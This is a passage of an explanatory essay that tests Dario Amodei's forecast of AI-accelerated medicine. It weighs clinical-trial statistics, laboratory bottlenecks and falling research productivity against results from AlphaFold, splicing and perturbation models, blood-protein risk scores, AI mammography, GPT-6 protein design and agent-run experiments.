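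Statistical calculations support his view that drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials. If half of patients survive a disease without a drug and 55% survive with it, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the drug raises survival to 80%, the trial needs only about 36 people in each group.

But a smaller trial isn't necessarily faster. A trial that measures five-year survival must follow its patients for five years, whether it enrolls 36 or 1,560. A small trial also reveals little about safety. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 36 people has less than a 4% chance of including one such case.

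Amodei's example of a fast success is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken about two. Regulators allowed emergency use in December 2020, and the first full US approval came in August 2021. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine worked extremely well, but its main trial involved about 43,000 people because only a small share would catch the disease in a few months. The main result was based on 170 infections, eight of them in vaccinated people. The trial finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same group would have needed roughly ten times as long to produce 170 cases.

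Alzheimer's is closer to that slower case, because it develops over decades. Even a drug that prevented it perfectly would take years to test, unless researchers had a biomarker that reliably predicted the disease. Amodei's one-year delay is plausible for treatments whose benefits appear within weeks, such as some for infections or severe cancers, but much less plausible for prevention.

### Slow experiments and poor data

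Some bottlenecks come long before a trial. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to Amodei's essay, the science editor Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but argues that the most important limits today are physical. Inserting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often can't predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene without trying it.

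Materials cost money too. McCarty reports that the price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters, or $300 of DNA. An AI might design 10,000 such proteins in a day, but the DNA to test them would cost $3 million.

Laboratory work also goes wrong in ways that are hard to detect with software alone. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and his group needed six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the cell cultures. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to detect an unexpected oily film.

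Amodei had already conceded that experiments are slow and good data scarce. He answers that a virtual biologist could choose better experiments, learn more from each, and invent faster methods. McCarty's example of a possible faster method is to use *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as the *E. coli* that most laboratories use. A virtual biologist could also ask a person to look at the dish. But McCarty sees a chicken-and-egg problem, because AI needs better data before it can understand cells well enough to speed up the experiments that would supply those data. This is mostly a risk to the early part of Amodei's 5 to 10 years. If the first improvements take several years, much less of the period remains for the fast progress that follows.

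Poor models of disease may be a larger obstacle. Researchers test a drug in cells and animals to predict what it will do in people, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. In 2012, Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, biologists gained gene sequencing, automated screening and many of the other tools that Amodei celebrates. This is some evidence against his belief that progress in medicine follows from such discoveries.

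In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that modestly improving how well a model predicts results in patients can help more than testing ten times as many compounds. A million virtual biologists using the same misleading mice would mostly find more drugs that work only in mice. Amodei expects AI to develop better animal models, cell models and simulations. If it does, Scannell's argument supports his view, because additional intelligence would help most by improving the models. Researchers would still have to check those models against results in human patients.

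### Would ten times the researchers make ten times the discoveries?

Economists have a more general reason for doubt. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in medicine and farming. People tend to make the easier discoveries first, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

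If the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, increasing it tenfold would take 100 times as many people. A million copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would equal 10 million researchers, about 20 times the 500,000 or so life scientists that McCarty counts in the United States. Discovery would then speed up by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. With ten million copies, the factor would be about 14.

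Amodei's number is therefore possible even with steeply diminishing returns, if the copies can get enough laboratories. He would add that the copies would be much more capable than the average researcher, and he argues that a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries. He also takes seriously the worry that data and social obstacles might keep intelligence from achieving much. In a note to the essay, he credits this worry to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully believes it. Yglesias also gave him the counterargument that people usually adopt new medicines once they exist, which is not true of some other technologies that work well.

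### How his forecast has changed

Amodei told Kamath in February 2026 that he was "about where I was before", neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. He was more careful about timing in Patel's interview early that year, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where he put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90% and had a hunch that it would take only one to three years.

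The little doubt he had about AI's abilities concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as making a discovery like CRISPR. A computer can quickly test whether a program works, which makes programming a good subject for training AI, but it may take years to find out whether a new idea in biology is important. He told Patel he was "almost certain" that AI would manage such discoveries anyway, because abilities learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to tasks that are harder to check. The doubt still matters because the whole case for the compressed century depends on such discoveries.

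He also said that after a new drug is discovered, somebody has to manufacture it, get it approved and distribute it. COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, by his account, and health workers are still trying to eliminate polio after decades of vaccination. He worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could handle them and that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". He wanted regulators to prepare for drugs with obvious benefits and to focus their rules less on drugs that barely work.

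His public statements became bolder later in the year. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that he predicted cures for most diseases within 5 to 10 years, after Claude found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes. According to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he made this conditional on AI playing a part in every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition directly addresses Amdahl's law, because no slow stage would be left without AI.

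In November 2026, Amodei made a simpler promise in a video for investors considering Anthropic's shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The founders' letter to the same investors said only that AI would "potentially" cure such diseases.

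In 2024, Amodei's aggressive timeline put the compressed century's results 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036, and the video also implies 2036 at the latest. But in the video, he dropped most of the essay's qualifications. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist, promised only "improved treatment" for heart disease, and wrote that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. If that is right, many people who already have Alzheimer's would still have it in 2036, even if a new drug could prevent every new case.

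## What AI has done for protein biology so far

Amodei's forecast is about general-purpose AI, but specialised models have produced most of AI's results in protein biology. Researchers train a specialised model on one kind of data, such as protein structures, to make one kind of prediction. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT-6, learns mainly from text and can attempt almost any task. The success of specialised models shows that neural networks can learn parts of biology, as Amodei hoped in 2012, but not that they can do a biologist's job.

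### Structure and binding

A protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. Google DeepMind largely solved this problem in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, which compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 learned to turn such clues into the positions of atoms by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured.

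Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how much of the predicted chain lies close to the measured one. AlphaFold 2 raised the median above 90 in 2020, and by 2024 scores had almost stopped rising. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that for most proteins, experimental error leaves little room for closer agreement. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports no wrong folds in 2024. Large proteins remain harder to predict. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins whose best score was below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

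The complications that Amodei listed for Kamath included binding but not shape, and the programs have further to go in predicting binding. CASP scores a predicted complex by the contacts between its proteins. If a program predicts 50 contacts, the real complex also has 50, and 40 are the same, the score is 0.8. The typical score for the 40 complexes in the 2024 contest was also 0.8, after a huge improvement in 2022 that came from AlphaFold. Antibodies are especially difficult because an antibody and the molecule it binds share no evolutionary history that could provide clues. Even a group that did impressively well on antibodies got poor results for three of the eight.

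AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict structures that include RNA, DNA and small molecules. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated many more candidates. AlphaFold 3 beat every competing group at placing small molecules on proteins, though most of those proteins were well-known drug targets. For RNA, neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training.

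The next contest ended in Rome in November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines in parallel and chooses among their results. A first place doesn't show how close the team's predictions came to the measured structures.

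Researchers now have predicted shapes for far more proteins than they could measure. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an open atlas that adds more. However, researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape how much of it a tumour makes, or whether any of it reaches the blood.

### Splicing

SpliceAI, published in 2019, uses the 10,000 letters of DNA around a position to predict whether the cell will splice there. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome uses a million letters at once. It predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement on human cells, including where the cell splices, how often it uses each site and which sites it joins. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched or beat the best other available model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects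 of small changes in DNA.

AlphaGenome could predict whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, with 90% accuracy, for 41% of the variants tested, more than double the 19% for an earlier model. It also came first in six of the seven splicing tests, but often by a small margin. In one test of harmful variants, it scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while Pangolin, a specialised splicing model, scored 0.64.

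*Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* reports an independent comparison that found no advantage for AlphaGenome. The test used 36 harmful and 103 harmless variants in genes for inherited eye disease. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful variant above a random harmless one. SpliceAI scored 0.917, Pangolin 0.916 and AlphaGenome 0.902, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

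The differences in splicing between tissues, which Amodei was complaining about, are harder to predict. *Generative modeling for RNA splicing prediction and design* (Wu, Maus and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model called TrASPr and compared it with older models at predicting the share of a gene's RNA copies that include a particular exon in heart, liver and part of the brain.

| Model | Correlation, all exons | Within 0.2 of the measured share | Correlation, exons that vary | Within 0.2 of the measured share |
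|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | 0.67 | 66% | 0.41 | 47% |
| Pangolin | 0.80 | 71% | 0.59 | 55% |
| TrASPr | 0.82 | 78% | 0.66 | 60% |

The results for all exons look better because most exons are easy to predict. Cells nearly always include them or nearly always leave them out, whatever the tissue, so a model can do well without learning anything about tissues. When Wu and colleagues kept only exons whose use changed noticeably between tissues, every model did worse, and even TrASPr's predictions were off by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases.

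TrASPr is still useful for finding things to test. Wu and colleagues confirmed hundreds of previously unknown differences between tissues that it had predicted. But all these models predict RNA, and biologists still disagree about how many splice forms become proteins that matter.

### Modification and position

Models are much better at predicting where a cell might modify a protein than whether it has done so. In 2023, Jared Johnson and colleagues used synthetic peptides to measure which sequences 303 human kinases prefer. They then suggested likely kinases for about 90,000 known phosphorylation sites. DeepMVP, a neural network published in 2025, was trained on nearly 400,000 sites to predict six types of modification.

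For a biomarker, a researcher needs to know how often a site carries a phosphate in a tumour compared with healthy tissue, and which modifications occur together on the same copy of the protein. The sequence is the same in both tissues, so a model that reads only the sequence gives the same prediction for both. Most training data also come from peptides, which no longer show which modifications occurred together on the whole protein.

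Predictions of a protein's location in the cell have a similar weakness. DeepLoc, a neural network from 2017, chose the right one of ten locations for 78% of proteins, but many proteins occur in more than one. The Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* combines a protein model with a language model, so it can explain in words why a protein probably has a certain function or location. A biologist can check that reasoning before doing an experiment.

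But a protein's usual location may not be the one that matters, as when cytochrome c leaks out of the mitochondria. PUPS, which researchers in Massachusetts published in 2025, comes closer to addressing this problem by combining a protein's sequence with microscope images of a particular cell. It can predict how a protein's location varies from cell to cell, including for proteins missing from its training data.

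### Reading mass spectra

Neural networks have also improved the method Amodei used at Stanford. Older search programs made little use of the expected strength of each fragment's signal. In 2019, a group led by Mathias Wilhelm and Bernhard Küster in Munich published Prosit, a neural network that predicts those strengths from the peptide's sequence.

To train Prosit, the researchers needed a large labelled dataset, like ImageNet but for peptides, so they made one. They had 550,000 peptides synthesised and collected 21 million good spectra from them. They knew which peptide had produced each spectrum, so every example was correctly labelled. With Prosit's predictions, search programs identified more peptides even when the researchers set the false discovery rate more than ten times lower.

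The gain was largest for the peptides that cells display to the immune system. Trypsin does not make these peptides, so they can start and end almost anywhere in a protein, and a search program has many more candidates to check. In 2021, the Munich group reported up to seven times as many identifications, and found that 87% of one controversial class of peptides in earlier studies might have been misidentified. In ordinary samples, where database searches already worked well, the improvement is usually much smaller.

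Other networks now separate the mixed signals in data-independent acquisition, the problem Amodei worked on. InstaNovo, published in 2025, reads a peptide's sequence from its spectrum without a database, which helps with antibodies and unknown organisms. None of these programs can identify a protein whose peptides never reached the detector.

### Predicting how a cell responds

A drug acts on a whole cell, so the hardest test for AI is to predict how a change to one part of a cell affects the rest. Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks meant for many uses, on RNA measurements from millions of single cells. They hoped the networks would learn how genes affect each other and predict the results of new experiments.

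In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple methods. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together, in leukaemia cells. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. They repeated the test with five random splits.

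Their main rival was a sum that anyone could do by hand:

prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − untreated cells

If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after a change to gene A and 7 after a change to gene B, the method predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 for both changes together. It assumes that genes never influence each other's effects. All seven neural networks made substantially larger errors than this method.

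The sum cannot predict interactions, cases where two changes together have a surprising effect. The team found 5,035 of these among 124,000 combinations, or about 4%. None of the networks predicted them better than simply assuming that treated cells were the same as untreated ones, although the networks should have had an advantage here. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were usually wrong when they did.

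In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody had changed in the training data. None consistently beat a prediction that simply averaged the results of the other experiments. The best method was a simple linear model first trained on experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of cells with no genes changed helped only a little. A network can learn from such data which genes are active together, but not which one controls the other, so more experiments may help more than larger networks.

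*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, a Pfizer study by Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), also found that a simple method beat the leading networks. *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. These results have made comparison with simple methods routine, and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* includes linear regression among its baselines.

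Researchers have since argued about how to measure success. Suppose an experiment raises the activity of ten genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. A prediction of no change has a total error of √10 ≈ 3.2. A model that gets all ten genes right but is wrong by 0.11 on each of the other 990 has an error of √(990 × 0.11²) ≈ 3.5, so it scores worse, although a biologist would find it much more useful. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they looked only at the genes that changed most.

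Newer models may do better. In 2025, the Arc Institute released State, which it had trained on more than 100 million cells from experiments that changed genes or added drugs, and reported that the model consistently beat simple linear methods. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that foundation models win on some measures and concludes that "the jury is still out". But even a perfect version of these models would predict only RNA, not whether a protein carries a phosphate, where it is or what it has bound to.

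### Risk scores from blood proteins

The search for biomarkers has improved mostly because researchers now have much better samples. UK Biobank collected blood from about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since, so the samples predate the diagnoses. A group of drug companies paid to measure nearly 3,000 proteins in the plasma of more than 50,000 of these volunteers, using pairs of antibodies instead of mass spectrometry. Each antibody carries a strand of DNA, and the two strands join only when both antibodies attach to the same protein. The laboratory then counts the joined strands.

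In 2024, Julia Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues used data from 41,931 of these people to predict who would develop 218 diseases within ten years. For 67 of the diseases, a score based on five to 20 proteins predicted better than basic information such as age, sex and weight. The probability of correctly ranking two people by risk typically rose by 0.07. For 52 diseases, including the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the proteins also predicted better than a model that included standard laboratory tests.

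The researchers could check only six of their 67 scores in a separate English study. All six held up well, which is far better than the 2002 ovarian cancer test did. Their method picked out a few useful proteins and added up their effects, which is closer to ordinary statistics than to AlexNet. Its success came more from stored blood and better measurement than from neural networks.

In another study relevant to the biomarker of ageing that Amodei hopes for, Austin Argentieri and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to estimate people's ages from 204 plasma proteins. The estimates correlated with real age at 0.94 in the United Kingdom, 0.92 in China and 0.94 in Finland. People whose estimated age was higher than their real age were more likely to become ill or die. However, a drug that lowered a person's estimated age might still not lengthen their life.

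### A better result from pictures

The strongest evidence that AI can help find cancer comes from mammograms (breast X-rays). In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. For half the women, software rated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden.

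Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial has not shown that fewer women die with AI screening, and some of the extra cancers it found might never have caused harm.

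The software learned from mammograms of breasts with and without cancer, much as AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, and did not need to represent any proteins. Screening programmes already had large archives of mammograms and records of who turned out to have cancer, so mammography had the labelled data that Amodei's protein research lacked.

### Protein design with GPT-6

Until recently, general-purpose models contributed little to results like these. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design proteins by reasoning in words and writing ordinary computer code. For example, GPT-6.2 would suggest how a small protein might bind to its target, then write a program to explore shapes that could bind that way.

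To make a protein that binds to a target, a designer needs a three-dimensional shape, an amino acid sequence that folds into that shape, and a way to choose which candidates to test. In OpenAI's first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the sequences and helped choose the candidates. The protein company Onava then made and tested them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results of this and two other experiments:

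| Task | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The last two rates are higher partly because those experiments started from antibodies that already worked. Designing a new protein is harder, and RFdiffusion, a specialised network from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. That rate is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2's, because the two studies used different sets of targets. Three targets appear in both, but they account for only nine of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). More than half of the 35 were against a single target, IL-17A.

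OpenAI has a stronger model that it uses only for research. According to a passage quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), this model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks". In a computer test of building a protein around a required feature, it succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the same test. These designs still need laboratory testing, and OpenAI says the models may have memorised parts of some tests.

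General models that seem to predict protein structures may also be relying on memory. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known proteins, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models mostly remember structures from their training. Memory may be enough for a biologist who needs the structure of a familiar protein, but it is less help with a protein unlike any that researchers have studied.

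A virtual biologist could run AlphaFold to predict structures, as a human biologist does. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier OpenAI model that was already very good at running protein design programs and rebuilding published biological AI tools. Developers are also combining language models and protein models. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a single model that learns from both protein sequences and ordinary text.

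Specialised protein models can also improve predictably with size. OpenAI reports in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* that larger versions of such a model, trained on more data, did steadily better on computer tests. Amodei had seen the same pattern in speech models. But OpenAI warns that these tests are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

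### AI that plans and runs experiments

Designing a molecule is only one part of a biologist's work. The best evidence that a general model can direct a series of experiments comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory. In February 2026, they published results from using GPT-5 to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures for robots to test, then used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, making a standard test protein cost 40% less than in the best previous work.

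This matches much of Amodei's description of a virtual biologist, including the robots. But the task was unusually suitable because the goal was one number, each round gave a quick and clear answer, and people had already chosen the problem. People also had to prepare materials and look after the equipment. The experiment used one main protein, so the recipe may work less well for others.

Robin, a group of AI agents that FutureHouse announced in 2025, had a more open task. Its developers asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste. It then proposed drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested the next experiment, while people did the laboratory work. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe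 for glaucoma. The drug made cells in a dish clear more waste, but that does not show that it would save patients' sight.

At Stanford, James Zou's group gave several AI agents the roles of scientists in a laboratory meeting, led by an AI "principal investigator". The agents, which ran on a general model, decided to modify existing nanobodies to target newer variants of the COVID-19 virus, and chose AlphaFold and other specialised programs to predict structures. People then tested 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants, according to the group's 2025 paper in *Nature*.

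Anthropic is trying something similar with two large research organisations, the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It announced the partnerships in February 2026, the month of the Kamath interview. The Howard Hughes researchers plan to connect AI agents to laboratory instruments and data analysis. The Allen Institute wants teams of agents to combine different kinds of biological data and help design experiments, which could cut months of analysis to hours. The announcement set out goals, so it is not yet evidence that Claude speeds up biological research.

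Amodei's argument depends on AI making discoveries as important as CRISPR, and none of these experiments is nearly that important. Claude's possible new way to edit genes, which he cited when he made his forecast bolder, could be more relevant. Its importance depends on whether other laboratories can reproduce it and turn it into a useful tool.

### What has reached patients

AI-supported mammography has changed the care of tens of thousands of women. One of the best-tested drugs developed with AI is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose which protein to block and which molecule to block it with.

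In a trial published in 2025, 71 Chinese patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit. Rentosertib is also a small molecule, the kind of drug Amodei considers less promising than peptides.

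The general models have not yet produced a comparable result in patients. Tests have shown only that GPT-6.2's 35 successful proteins bind to their targets. Researchers still have to find out whether the proteins bind only to those targets, remain stable, have a useful effect and are safe.
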